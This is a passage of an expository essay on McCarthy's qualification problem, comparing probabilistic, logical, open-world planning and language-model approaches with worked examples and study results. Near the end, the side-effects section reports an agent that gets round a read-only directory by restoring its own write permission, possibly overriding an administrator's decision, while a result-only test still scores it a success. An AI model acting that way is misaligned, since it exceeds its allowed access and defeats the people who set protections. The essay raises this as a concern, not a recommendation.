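His second argument, which he thought more important, was that people first picture a river with no bridge and no sea monster, and consider such things later, if at all. Probabilities require a sample space, the set of all possible outcomes, such as the six faces of a die. People at the river have usually not formed a sample space that includes the monster, so something other than probability must produce that first picture. McCarthy thought the same was true of fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true.

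In the 1984 draft of his paper on applying circumscription, McCarthy gave probability a larger role. One of the seven uses he listed for nonmonotonic reasoning was to express probabilistic information in a streamlined form when numerical probabilities are unavailable. In this use, an exception has an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Other uses do not involve probability. In an example he took from Doyle, a meeting will be on Wednesday unless someone explicitly decides otherwise. This is a policy, and it holds however often the group changes its plans. McCarthy also conceded that circumscription cannot weigh evidence and is appropriate when the information permits "snap decisions".

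### How small risks add up

Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, argued that probability is all AI needs for reasoning under uncertainty. He defined the probability of a statement as a measure of someone's belief in it given particular evidence, so a probability does not have to be a frequency. This answers McCarthy's first argument, because a person given the text of the puzzle can believe to some degree that there is a bridge without any record of similar crossings.

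Cheeseman regarded logic as an approximation of probability. Treating a statement as certain when its probability is close to 1 makes reasoning easier and often does no harm. But he thought default logic forced a different kind of reasoning into logical form. He wanted to replace the default that birds fly unless proved otherwise with "most birds fly", and to treat this as one piece of evidence to combine with others.

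The approximation fails for long plans. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing for some unlisted reason. The probability that they all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the plan will probably fail. An agent that minimizes abnormality would still conclude that it works. McCarthy's infinitesimals explain the discrepancy, since a hundred infinitesimal risks still add up to an infinitesimal one. To have a 95% chance of completing this plan, the agent would need to reduce the risk at each step to about one in 2,000.

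The 37% figure also assumes that the failures are independent. If they have a single common cause and always occur together, the plan succeeds 99% of the time, but if no two can occur together, it always fails, because the hundred 1% risks add up to 100%. Cheeseman held that independence is the only consistent assumption for someone who knows nothing about how the events interact. It is a special case of maximum entropy, the principle of spreading belief as evenly as the known facts allow. He acknowledged that this principle leads to stronger predictions than the information warrants, because it treats the information as complete. But he argued that without such predictions it is hard to discover that something is missing, and McCarthy could have made nearly the same argument for circumscription.

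Defaults also leave out the consequences of being wrong. Suppose inspecting a hull takes five minutes, and setting out in a boat with a hole wastes ten hours. If 1% of boats have holes, skipping the inspection loses six minutes on average, so the inspection is worthwhile. If only 0.5% have holes, skipping it loses three minutes on average, so the traveler should go without inspecting. A default that hulls are sound leads to skipping the inspection in both cases. McCarthy's example of a person deciding whether to cross a railway track has the same structure, though with much higher stakes.

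Some researchers looked for methods between default assumptions and numerical probability. Geffner (1988), in *On the Logic of Defaults*, derived six rules for default reasoning from an interpretation that draws on probability and relevance. Neufeld and Poole, in *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults*, proposed a graph that records whether one fact makes another more probable, but not by how much. Such methods are useful when numbers are unavailable, but they cannot reproduce the calculation for the 100-step plan. Cheeseman noted that a method without numbers may identify the most probable option but cannot show when even that option is unlikely.

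### One number for everything unlisted

Judea Pearl, whose 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* helped to establish probability in AI, saw it as a way to summarize exceptions instead of listing or ignoring them. The noisy-OR model shows how this can work. Each listed cause has its own chance of producing an effect, independently of the others. The model can also include a "leak" term, λ, for the chance that the effect occurs for a reason not on the list. (The name has nothing to do with holes in boats.) The probability that the boat fails is:

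P(failure) = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…

The probability that the boat works is (1 − λ) multiplied by (1 − q) for each listed cause that is present, where q is that cause's chance of stopping the boat and λ is the chance that something unlisted stops it. Suppose q is 0.6 for a hole and 0.8 for a missing oar, and λ is 0.01. A boat with neither fault fails 1% of the time. A boat with only a hole fails with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.4, or about 60%, and a boat with both faults fails about 92% of the time.

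The leak term resembles McCarthy's "something wrong with the boat", since both cover causes that no one has named. The leak also has a size, which helps after a failure. Suppose that 2% of boats have holes and that this one has its oars. If it fails, the chance that it has a hole is:

(0.02 × 0.604) / (0.02 × 0.604 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.55

There is therefore a 45% chance that the boat has no hole and failed for an unlisted reason. If the traveler inspects the hull and finds it sound, only an unlisted reason can explain the failure. With the abnormality predicate, the traveler had no such guidance about where to look.

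McCarthy's approach is also more expressive because it treats obstacles as things, so a reasoner can state that two unknown things are wrong, or that yesterday's unknown fault is still there today. A single leak term cannot distinguish these cases. It also applies to only one effect, so a leak term for boat failures covers the sea monster but not the bridge, which is an extra way to cross.

Someone must also choose λ. If ten of the last 1,000 crossings failed for no listed reason, 0.01 is a sensible estimate, but a traveler at an unfamiliar river has no such record. *The probability of green cheese*, an essay on the website Meaningness, tries to reach the number by adding guesses, perhaps 0.01 for a missing oar, about the same for a hole and 0.001 for a broken arm, followed by electric eels and an invasion of space aliens. It argues that the total will eventually exceed 1 if the list continues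 and will underestimate the risk if it stops. The first claim is too strong, because the guesses can shrink fast enough for their sum to stay small, and adding the probabilities of faults that can occur together counts some failures twice. The second claim is right, and it is the reason for including a leak term. But whoever sets that term has to estimate the risk from everything the list omits without knowing what those things are.

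### The cannibal who steals the boat

McCarthy wanted a program to infer that the travelers succeed with probability 0.9 in the altered puzzle where a lone cannibal steals the boat with probability 1/10. He did not show how the program would get this answer, and the most obvious calculation gives a lower probability.

Amarel's plan, as McCarthy printed it in 2003, has four trips by a lone cannibal. If each is an independent risk, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The version printed in 1980 has three such trips, because a missionary makes the first return trip. If a missionary makes the last return trip too, only two remain:

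331 → 220 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 111 → 000

This plan also takes eleven crossings, but it succeeds with probability 0.9², or 0.81. No legal plan can avoid the two remaining trips, from 300 to 311 and from 020 to 031, because every other return trip at those points either gets missionaries eaten or undoes the previous crossing. If the trips are independent, the highest possible probability of success is therefore 0.81.

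McCarthy noticed that the 1/10 could instead describe a cannibal's character, so that a thief always steals the boat when alone and an honest cannibal never does. Suppose each cannibal independently has a 1/10 chance of being a thief. In any eleven-crossing plan, the cannibal who makes the first of the two unavoidable trips is still on the starting bank during the second, so a different cannibal has to make that one. The plan's probability of success is therefore again at most 0.81.

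Two extra crossings make 0.9 possible. After the sixth crossing, the first lone rower goes back to the far bank with a missionary, and the cannibal waiting there returns with a missionary. The first rower is now the only cannibal on the far bank and can make the second lone trip as well. If he did not steal the boat the first time, he never will. The possible answers are:

| What the 1/10 describes | Plan | Chance of success |
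|---|---|---|
| Each lone trip, independently | Eleven crossings, four lone trips | 0.66 |
| Each lone trip, independently | Eleven crossings, three lone trips | 0.73 |
| Each lone trip, independently | Eleven crossings, two lone trips | 0.81 |
| Each cannibal's character, independently | Eleven crossings | At most 0.81 |
| Each cannibal's character, independently | Thirteen crossings, one lone rower | 0.9 |
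| One character shared by all the cannibals | Any of these | 0.9 |

McCarthy's answer of 0.9 therefore holds only if being a thief is a fixed trait of each cannibal and the plan is longer than eleven crossings, or if the cannibals are either all thieves or all honest. The 1/10 could also be the risk for the whole journey, though his sentence does not suggest this. He proposed a formula that makes probabilities independent by default, and he wanted to add such assumptions without basing the whole formalism on probability. With that default, however, an eleven-crossing plan cannot give 0.9.

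The example favors the probabilists in one way, because merely assuming no theft gives no reason to prefer two lone trips to four. But no one can use the 1/10 in a calculation without first deciding what it is the probability of.

### Noticing a new possibility

Cheeseman's paper does little to weaken McCarthy's second argument. He described practical reasoning as combining logic, which includes finding the possibilities, with probability, which includes weighing them. He suggested that a robot could estimate the risk of someone entering its work area by generating random scenarios consistent with its knowledge, but these scenarios can contain only things the robot can already represent.

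McCarthy's method lets someone add a new case without changing the old axioms, but does not determine how strongly to believe it. Neither approach covered how a person's degrees of belief should change when they first think of the bridge. Philosophers and economists now study this problem under the name "awareness growth."

Being unaware of something is different from giving it zero probability. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that someone who gives a bridge zero probability is certain there is none and would bet everything on that. Someone who has never thought about bridges has no opinion either way. The usual Bayesian rule for learning a fact A replaces the probability of each statement B with P(B and A)/P(A). This requires a probability for A beforehand, which an unaware person does not have.

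The most prominent proposal comes from Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Their rule is that becoming aware of new possibilities should not change the relative probabilities of the old ones. With P for the old probabilities and P⁺ for the new ones:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Here A and B are simple statements that cannot both be true and that had positive probabilities. Suppose a traveler finds the missionaries and cannibals already across the river, and thinks it 75% likely that they used a boat and 25% likely that they waded. A companion suggests a bridge. If the traveler now gives the bridge 20%, the boat drops to 60% and wading to 20%, which keeps their ratio at three to one. This reverses ordinary Bayesian learning, in which people rule out possibilities and keep the ratios among the rest. Ruling out the bridge would therefore restore the original 75% and 25%.

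Maximum entropy can break this rule. Cheeseman considered five meaningless "concepts", a to e, each with probability 1/5. If someone then learns that a is either f or g, spreading belief evenly gives each of the six remaining concepts 1/6. The two parts of a now total 1/3, so a has become twice as probable as b merely because someone described it in more detail. Reverse Bayesianism would keep a at 1/5 and divide that between f and g. Cheeseman replied that the arbitrariness disappears once the concepts correspond to physical possibilities, but a traveler who has just thought of a bridge may not know how to divide up the physical possibilities either.

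Karni and Vierø derived their rule from assumptions about choice, including that a person's ranking of lotteries does not depend on which actions are under consideration. Schipper reports that he and a colleague tested such an assumption in experiments and could not reject it. Those experiments only added new outcomes to lotteries, so they are weak evidence about discoveries that change how people see a whole situation.

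### When the old ratios should change

The reverse Bayesian rule does not determine how much probability to give the new possibility. The traveler could give the bridge 80%, leaving 15% for the boat and 5% for wading, and still follow the rule. A more serious objection is that keeping the old ratios is sometimes wrong.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe someone whose partner claimed to be working late, but who then sees the partner entering a best friend's house. The observer concludes that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party. The observer had never thought of this, and it reasonably makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship.

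The same can happen when someone divides existing possibilities more finely. In another of their examples, a person with poor French and German wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, then realizes that its language might be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is simple-minded and probably chose a film with easy language. The person associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy.

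One could defend the rule by dividing such cases into two steps. The person first becomes aware of the party, keeping the old ratios, and then learns something that changes those ratios. Steele and Stefánsson reject this because nothing happens between the steps to explain the second change. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani by separating two different stages. Roussos argues that a theory must first describe how the set of possibilities changes, and only then specify how to extend beliefs to the new set. This order seems sensible because one cannot preserve the probability of an old possibility without knowing which new possibilities correspond to it.

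The objection matters a great deal for the qualification problem. Suppose a traveler thinks it 98% likely that the boat will cross safely and 2% likely that it will sink, and then realizes that there may be a weir downstream. If the 2% came from long experience of this river, it already includes accidents at any weir, so the traveler can keep the ratio and attribute some of the 2% to the weir. But if the 2% came from calmer rivers, sinking should become more likely relative to crossing, and the rule gives the wrong answer because it keeps the ratio fixed. Reverse Bayesianism therefore works better for the bridge, which is another way to cross, than for a new qualification, which is usually a reason to trust the boat less.

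Schipper raises a different objection, about people who are not fully confident in their original probabilities. Suppose someone is 90% confident that two possibilities are equally likely and 10% confident that the first is twice as likely as the second, and acts on whichever view has the most support. On becoming aware of something new, the person can extend the first view in ten ways, each with 9% support, but the second in only one way, which keeps its 10%. The second view now has more support than any single extension of the first, so the person switches to it and the ratio changes from 1:1 to 2:1, although every extension obeyed the rule. This result depends on choosing a single view, and a person who averaged the views, weighted by their support, would keep the same ratio throughout.

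Another approach is to reserve some probability in advance for "none of the above". In Schipper's example, a person drawing balls from an urn assigns probability 1/2 to red, 1/4 to blue and 1/4 to any new color. After drawing a green ball, the person divides the last quarter between green and colors still unseen, and leaves red and blue unchanged. This works like a leak term, and it suits an urn because a new color is no evidence about the proportions of red and blue. The surprise party was evidence about the affair, so an observer who had reserved probability for unknown explanations would still not have known how to revise the rest.

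Reserving probability for an unknown outcome also doesn't specify how bad that outcome would be. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine, and their model includes a value for those consequences as well as a probability. The traveler at an unfamiliar river could set aside 5% for trouble of an unknown kind, but the decision to get into the boat still depends on whether that trouble is more likely to mean wet shoes or drowning.

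## Open-world planning compared with the logical approach

A traveler who sets aside 5% for unknown trouble accepts that the model of the crossing is incomplete but doesn't know what it leaves out. Planning researchers use "open world" for several kinds of incompleteness, and a method that handles one kind can be useless for another.

### Four ways a model can be incomplete

| What the model lacks | At the river | What would fill the gap |
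|---|---|---|
| The value of a fact it can express | Whether this boat has its oars | Looking in the boat |
| An object of a kind it can express | A second boat behind the reeds | Searching the bank |
| A precondition or an effect | Rowing needs rowlocks, but the rule omits them | A new or changed rule |
| A concept | A permit to cross, in a theory with no term for permits | A new term, and rules that use it |

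*Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* describes a way to represent and update what an agent knows when the set of all objects is unknown or infinite. In *A neurosymbolic cognitive architecture framework for handling novelties in open worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues (2024) use "open world" more broadly to mean an environment where new objects, agents and events can appear and contradict what the agent previously understood.

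The closed-world assumption has also acquired a broader meaning outside logic. In *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023) use the term for the assumption that designers know every relevant characteristic of the environment before they deploy an agent. A planner can drop the logical assumption and keep the broader one. It would then answer "unknown" when asked whether the oars are in the boat, but would still treat oars as the only requirement for rowing.

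The qualification problem is mainly about missing preconditions. It extends to missing concepts, because the theory may have no terms for the obstacle. Unknown values are relevant only through McCarthy's complaint about long rules, as when a traveler knows that rowing needs sound rowlocks but has not checked them. An unknown object is a qualification if it can prevent the crossing, as a sea monster can, but not if it only provides another way to cross, as a second boat does.

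### Recording where the facts are complete

Giving up the closed-world assumption creates another problem. Suppose a program has to print every file in a directory. If it assumes that it already knows about all the files, it may miss some. Without that assumption, it can never conclude that it has finished, because there may always be another file.

Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, described XII, a planner that falls between the closed-world and open-world assumptions. It controlled a software robot that issued UNIX commands. XII keeps one database of facts, each marked true or false, and a second that records where the first is complete. An entry LCW(Φ), for "local closed world", means that every true instance of the formula Φ is in the first database.

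To answer a question, XII searches its facts for the statement. If the statement is absent, XII checks whether an LCW entry covers it. The answer is false if one does and unknown otherwise. For example, the command "ls -a" lists all the files in a directory. After running it in /tex, XII records the files it found, paper.tex and proofs.tex, and adds the entry LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex)), where parent.dir(f, d) means that file f is in directory d. This entry replaces an endless list of files that are not in /tex. The answer to whether a file called foo is in /tex is now false, but whether foo is in /papers is still unknown.

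XII can also lose this kind of knowledge. If it has recorded the length of every file in /papers and then compresses one, that file's new length is unknown, so the record is no longer complete. Moving a file of unknown length into the directory has the same effect, but moving a file out does not.

LCW entries also prevent pointless searches. If an airline reports all its own flights and none is under $80, there is no reason to ask travel agents about the same flights. Etzioni and colleagues (1997), in *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning*, reported that the method is sound and efficient. It is also incomplete, so it can miss conclusions that follow from what the agent knows.

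One improvement over circumscription is that XII assumes completeness only where there is a reason to, such as a command that lists everything, whereas circumscription treats an inspected hull and an unseen one alike. However, XII can do this only for formulas it already has, and no command lists everything that could stop a file from printing. XII's rule for "ls" has a few stated preconditions, including that the directory is readable, and the method doesn't help it discover others. Local closed-world knowledge therefore helps with unknown values and unknown objects, but not with the qualification problem.

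### How HYDRA detects a change

An agent that cannot list what its model leaves out can still notice when its predictions fail. The American defense research agency DARPA funded work on this through its SAIL-ON program (Science of AI and Learning for Open-world Novelty). One result was HYDRA, which Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*.

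HYDRA plans with a model written in PDDL+, a language for describing the agent's actions, outside events such as a collision, and continuous processes such as a ball's flight. Mohan and colleagues tested HYDRA in three simulated domains built by other research groups. In CartPole++, the agent pushes a cart to keep the pole on it upright for 200 steps. In Science Birds, a version of Angry Birds, it launches birds from a slingshot to kill pigs sheltering in structures. In PogoStick, which runs in a version of Minecraft, it gathers and trades materials to make a pogo stick.

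Each trial begins with ordinary episodes. The experimenters then change one thing about the world between two episodes, and the change lasts for the rest of the trial. They do not tell HYDRA when the change happens or what it is.

HYDRA's main test for novelty compares the states its plan predicted with the states it observed. In simplified notation, the inconsistency score over n states is:

C = (1/n) Σᵢ γⁱ × distance(observedᵢ, predictedᵢ)

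The discount γ is between 0 and 1, so later states count for less, which keeps small errors that build up over time from dominating the score. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the distances for three successive states, numbered from 0, are 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The score is (0 + 0.09 + 0.243) / 3, or 0.111. This is above the CartPole++ threshold of 0.009, so HYDRA would flag its model as no longer fitting.

The designers chose a different measure and threshold for each domain. In Science Birds, a shot's score is the error in the bird's maximum height, plus 50 if a pig that should have died survives or one that should have survived dies. The threshold is 10, so one such pig is enough to exceed it. Because its model of the game is rough, HYDRA waits until scores have exceeded the threshold in more than three consecutive episodes.

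HYDRA also checks for unfamiliar objects. Mohan and colleagues report 100% accuracy on six types of Science Birds level, but also that the program took a new orange bird for a known red one. A third test compares the reward the agent receives with the reward a neural network expects. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for this test, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

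| Change in Science Birds | Score of the reward test |
|---|---|
| Gravity stops affecting birds | 0.909 |
| A butterfly adds health to nearby pigs | 0.865 |
| A magician turns objects into pigs | 0.855 |
| An area kills any bird that enters | 0.764 |
| A new orange bird appears | 0.536 |
| A timed storm pushes birds off course | 0.528 |

The reward test is therefore nearly useless for detecting the orange bird, which the object test also missed. That mattered little, since the agent could still play the level. Missing the storm is more worrying, because it is an outside event that can spoil a sound plan.

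### How HYDRA repairs its model

Once HYDRA infers that something has changed, it searches for an edit to its model that would explain its observations. The designers supply a list of numbers HYDRA may alter and a step size for each. In CartPole++, these include the strength of gravity and the cart's mass, which is normally 1 and can change in steps of 1.

The search starts from the unedited model and tries each possible step. For each edited model, HYDRA simulates the plan it just carried out and compares the simulation with what happened. It then extends the most promising edits, preferring those that are short and lower the inconsistency score, until the score falls below the threshold. When the experimenters made the cart ten times heavier, HYDRA found a repair that raised the mass by 9 and changed nothing else, which lowered the score to about 0.0068. The search took 19 seconds when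 HYDRA could alter several numbers at once, and an average of 1.34 seconds when it could alter only one.

HYDRA then plans with the repaired model. Some of the results were:

| Domain | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole++ | Cart ten times heavier | Reward fell to about 40% of the maximum and returned to about 100% in as few as six episodes |
| CartPole++ | Pushes twice as strong | Reward fell by 80–90% and recovered within a couple of episodes |
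| CartPole++ | Gravity about eight times stronger | Repeated repairs failed, because no one could have controlled the cart |
| Science Birds | Stronger gravity | Performance recovered by episode 28, after a change that followed episode 7 |
| PogoStick | Two, three or five times as many logs from each source | The model was correct by the next episode, and the average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000 |

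For comparison, Mohan and colleagues trained a neural network to play CartPole++ without an explicit model. With the heavier cart, its reward fell to about 20% of the maximum and reached only about 40% after 300 more episodes of learning. HYDRA could change one number and keep the rest of its model. With gravity about doubled, HYDRA made no repairs because its old model still produced good plans.

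These results are strong for changes of this kind, although each average in the first two domains comes from only five or ten trials. The PogoStick result also shows that an agent can use the same method to find opportunities. A program that looked for explanations only after a failure would have kept cutting wood it no longer needed.

HYDRA can also respond to a change without identifying it. In one altered level of Science Birds, hitting the lower pig first knocks down a tower of blocks, which then shields the upper pig. HYDRA moves the first task on its list to the end, and so learns to shoot the upper pig first. This makes the level winnable again, though HYDRA hits the upper pig only about half the time.

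However, none of the model repairs adds a precondition. HYDRA can change only the numbers on its list, and Mohan and colleagues leave adding or removing preconditions and effects for future work. If a boat moved more slowly than expected, a program of this kind could correct its speed, but if the oars were missing, it could not add a rule that rowing needs oars. By contrast, McCarthy could require oars in the river puzzle by adding sentences to his theory, but he needed "minor brain surgery" to change three missionaries to four.

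### Being told and finding out

In McCarthy's story about travelling from Glasgow to Moscow, a person adds the fact that the ticket is gone, whereas HYDRA has to infer from its own failed predictions that something has changed. A recent experiment measured how much harder this is for agents based on language models.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested agents that carry out tasks by typing commands at a terminal. Their program AGNI searches a successful run for a condition that the run depended on but that was not stated in the instructions, such as permission to write to a certain directory. It then changes the environment so that the condition is false. It keeps the altered task only if the old solution fails and another solution works.

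AGNI's task is close to McCarthy's qualification problem but easier, because AGNI has to find only some of the conditions that one completed run depended on. Finding these conditions lets it create obstacles on demand, like the missing oars in McCarthy's river-crossing example.

Singh and colleagues ran seven language models on 140 pairs of original and altered tasks from one collection. On average, the models solved 84.1% of the original tasks and 53.4% of the altered versions. A model's success on the original tasks was a poor guide to how well it would adapt to the changes. GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the originals and 61.9% of the altered tasks, while Kimi-2.6 solved 92.7% and 74.7%.

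The experimenters then described the change in the instructions, without saying how to respond to it. This recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance. Most of the difficulty was therefore in discovering the change, the kind of information that a person supplied to McCarthy's reasoner, but some difficulty remained even when the agents knew about it.

The main obstacle came after the models noticed that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized the change in about 80% of their runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% and revised its approach in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 diagnosed it in only 55.3% and revised its approach in 47.1%. The models that adapted poorly were more likely to retry what had already failed, much as PLANEX, which did not diagnose failures, would keep pushing a stuck box.

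Training in an unchanging environment raised the success rate of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 36.3% to 56.9% on original tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on altered ones. When half of the training tasks were altered versions of the other half, the model reached 29.5% on new altered tasks.

The experiment covers one change at a time, and AGNI kept an altered task only if GPT-5.5 had solved it at least once. The success rates therefore provide little information about obstacles that would stop every agent, or about several problems occurring together.

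### When a program performs the surgery

McCarthy wanted people to be able to extend a theory by adding sentences, but HYDRA overwrites numbers in existing rules, which by his standard is brain surgery. His main objection to surgery, though, was that a person has to know which part of the theory to change. A program that can search its own model and test each edit does not need a person to tell it which part to change.

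Testing edits against the world even solves a problem that can't be solved by reasoning from sentences alone. Costello's two equivalent theories of the river puzzle gave different capacities for the boat once there were four missionaries, and nothing they implied could settle which was right. An agent could find out by watching three people try to get into the boat.

However, more than one edit sometimes fits the observations. In ideal projectile flight, the path of a bird launched at a given angle depends only on gravity divided by the square of its speed. Multiplying gravity by 1.44 therefore changes the path in the same way as dividing the launch speed by 1.2. HYDRA can change either number in Science Birds, and its score there is based on the bird's height and which pigs survive. The two repairs would fit equally well, apart from differences in how hard the bird hits.

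HYDRA can aim at a stationary pig equally well whether it chooses stronger gravity or a lower launch speed. But with the lower launch speed, the model predicts that the bird takes 20% longer to reach any point on its path, so the wrong choice could make the bird miss a moving target. An added sentence such as "gravity is stronger here" would avoid this problem only because whoever wrote it already knew the cause.

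Surgery can also make a change hard to undo. When someone frees a block from the glue, FLUX restores the assumption that it can be moved. A program that has overwritten a number must search again to recover the old value, unless it kept a record. However, HYDRA's search represents a repair as a list of edits to the original model. An agent could store that list separately and drop it when the world returned to normal, which would make the repair much closer to an elaboration.

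McCarthy wanted theories in which a simple change in the world needs only a simple change in the description. Such theories are as useful to a program that edits its own model as they are to a person. HYDRA adapted easily to the heavier cart because its model stored the cart's mass as a single number. If the designers had written the mass separately into two rules, HYDRA would have had to change both, and its faster search, which changes only one number, would never have found the repair.

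Newer systems can change more than numbers. *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) aims to recognize many types of change immediately and characterize them from few observations. *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (2025) describes TAPAS, in which several language-model agents adapt a planning model to new constraints. TAPAS had an 88.42% success rate across a set of standard planning domains.

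*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses only language models to repair planning models. A language model can propose any edit it can write down, but without a separate check, nothing guarantees that the edited planning model fits the world. HYDRA's search considers few kinds of edit but checks each one against what the agent observed. A system could combine the two approaches by letting a language model propose repairs and rejecting any that do not fit the observations, though a repair that passes may still be wrong about situations the agent has not met.

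### When the model has no word for the problem

If a planning model has no term for visas, changing its numbers or rearranging its existing preconditions cannot repair it. HYDRA can flag an object it does not recognize and then shoot at it or pick it up, but it does not learn how that kind of object behaves.

*CLIMB* (2024) describes a system that can extend its vocabulary. When a plan fails, one module takes the planning model, the plan, the state of the world before and after, and an error message in ordinary language, and proposes names and descriptions for new predicates. Another module then rewrites the planning model to use them and updates the description of the current situation, for example to record that a stack of blocks has fallen over.

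The error message may supply much of the missing knowledge. A traveler who is told "You need a visa for Moscow" learns both the concept of a visa and the rule that requires one, but would learn neither from a locked gate alone. A language model may also supply the condition from its general knowledge, without such a message.

The agent in *SCOPE* (2026) can explore without waiting for a failure. It first builds a description of the world from images and the task, using predicates for objects' changing states, lasting properties and relations to one another. It can then plan with this description or explore further to expand it, much as a sensible person at McCarthy's river would look for a bridge before assuming there is none.

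McCarthy's work on contexts showed how to link an old vocabulary to a new one so that old rules would remain usable, but it left open how a program would discover that it needed new terms. *CLIMB* and *SCOPE* address that question. However, rewriting the model is a cruder way to connect new terms to old ones than McCarthy's, because any rewrite can break a working rule.

### Plans that succeed and cause harm

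All the methods so far react to a discrepancy or a failed plan, but some omissions produce neither. An action can meet every qualification and work as planned, yet also have an effect no one wanted.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that goes through puddles at full speed and splashes pedestrians. Its designers tested that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules, but its model does not represent splashing as undesirable. Suppose it has three ways to make a journey:

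| Way to drive | Minutes | Penalty for splashing |
|---|---|---|
| Through the puddles at full speed | 20 | 6 |
| Slowing down at each puddle | 21 | 1 |
| A dry detour | 27 | 0 |

If the model includes only the time, the car chooses the first option. It predicts that the journey will take 20 minutes, and it does. A monitor like HYDRA's that tracked only the car's position and the time would give a score of zero. An abnormality predicate would not help either, because nothing prevented the car from arriving.

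A planner should count the harm of splashing pedestrians as a cost of the plan, rather than make the absence of pedestrians a precondition of driving through a puddle. The precondition would be too strict, because the car would have no plan if every road to the destination had puddles and pedestrians, even though slowing down might be acceptable to everyone.

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method of this kind from their earlier work. The agent learns a penalty from people's feedback on its behavior, then minimizes that penalty while keeping its performance on the assigned task within a set allowance of the best possible. With no allowance, the car would keep splashing people. With an allowance of two minutes, it would slow down at the puddles, and with seven, it would take the detour. Because the task has priority, the researchers do not recommend the method when side effects could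 threaten safety.

A more complete model of cause and effect would not be enough by itself. Splashing is a ramification of driving through water, so someone could add it to the model. But even if the car could then predict splashing perfectly, it would have no reason to avoid it. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the same point about a robot that can detect the scratch it has left on a wall but has no information that anyone minds.

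Another approach penalizes an agent for disturbing its surroundings, relative to a baseline such as the state in which it started. The penalty resembles the default that facts persist, but it gives the agent a preference for changing little, rather than a prediction that little will change. The penalty too depends on what the agent can represent, and it can discourage changes that people would welcome.

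Recovering from an obstacle can itself be harmful. As an example of a failed assumption, Singh and colleagues describe a directory that has become read-only, and suggest that an agent could adapt by restoring its write permission. This is a good repair if the change was an accident, but if an administrator made the directory read-only to protect its contents, the agent has overridden that decision. The task would count as a success either way, because the test checks only the original goal. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that completing a task may involve harmful actions or break operating rules, and argue that evaluations should assess behavior as well as results.

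This difficulty does not arise in McCarthy's river puzzle, because the text states the harm to avoid, which is someone being eaten. A traveler giving instructions for a real crossing would probably mention only reaching the far bank and leave such harms unstated.

### Evidence of influence

Planning researchers in the 1990s drew openly on the logical tradition. In *Tractable Closed World Reasoning with Updates*, Golden, Weld and Etzioni (1994) describe their work on local closed worlds as a "middle position" between logical theories, including circumscription, and planners that made the closed-world assumption without reasoning about it. The record of the 1997 paper by Etzioni and colleagues lists circumscription as a keyword, and the paper cites Lifschitz's *Closed-World Databases and Circumscription*.

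*Using Contextually Closed Queries for Local Closed-World Reasoning in Rough Knowledge Databases* (Doherty, Kachniarz and Szałas, 2004) in turn used techniques from circumscription, which belongs to the logical approach, to generalize local closed-world queries. Doherty had earlier worked on the qualification problem, using the example of the passenger who carries a gun to the airport.

The link to research on side effects is weaker. Saisubramanian and colleagues name "the qualification and ramification problems" among the reasons why no model is complete, but they cite a 2017 article by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich rather than McCarthy. They use McCarthy's name for the problem, but their methods do not visibly draw on his logic. Kamar also co-authored *When Successful Strategies Fail*, which presents its subject as part of open-world learning and cites work from 2020 onward for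 the general idea.

Mohan and colleagues do not cite McCarthy either. HYDRA's cycle of prediction, discrepancy, explanation and replanning closely resembles the one in FLUX, but they credit research on diagnosing faulty machines. They discuss a 2010 paper by Thomas Eiter and others on updating a description of actions when someone supplies new statements, which is close to elaboration tolerance. They distinguish that problem from their own task of learning from observations. Their planning language extends PDDL, which Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced in 1998, eleven years after McDermott gave up on the logical approach.

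## Language models on altered puzzles and unstated conditions

In his 2003 paper, McCarthy predicted that researchers who did not use logic would also have to face elaboration tolerance, and suggested that they might not have noticed it yet. He used English as his standard of tolerance but left out the translation from English to logic, partly because researchers did not yet have a suitable logical language.

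Large language models make these views testable. Their training text includes a great deal about boats, rivers and oars, and an experimenter can pose an elaboration just by adding an English sentence to the puzzle.

### McCarthy's puzzles in English

Joohyung Lee, who had encoded the elaborations for the Causal Calculator, returned to them two decades later. Ishay and Lee (2025), in *LLM+AL*, gave several models the original puzzle and sixteen of the altered versions in English:

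| Model | Date of test | Correct out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | May 2024 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | May 2024 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4 | May 2024 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4, writing and running Python programs | May 2024 | 5 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 7 |

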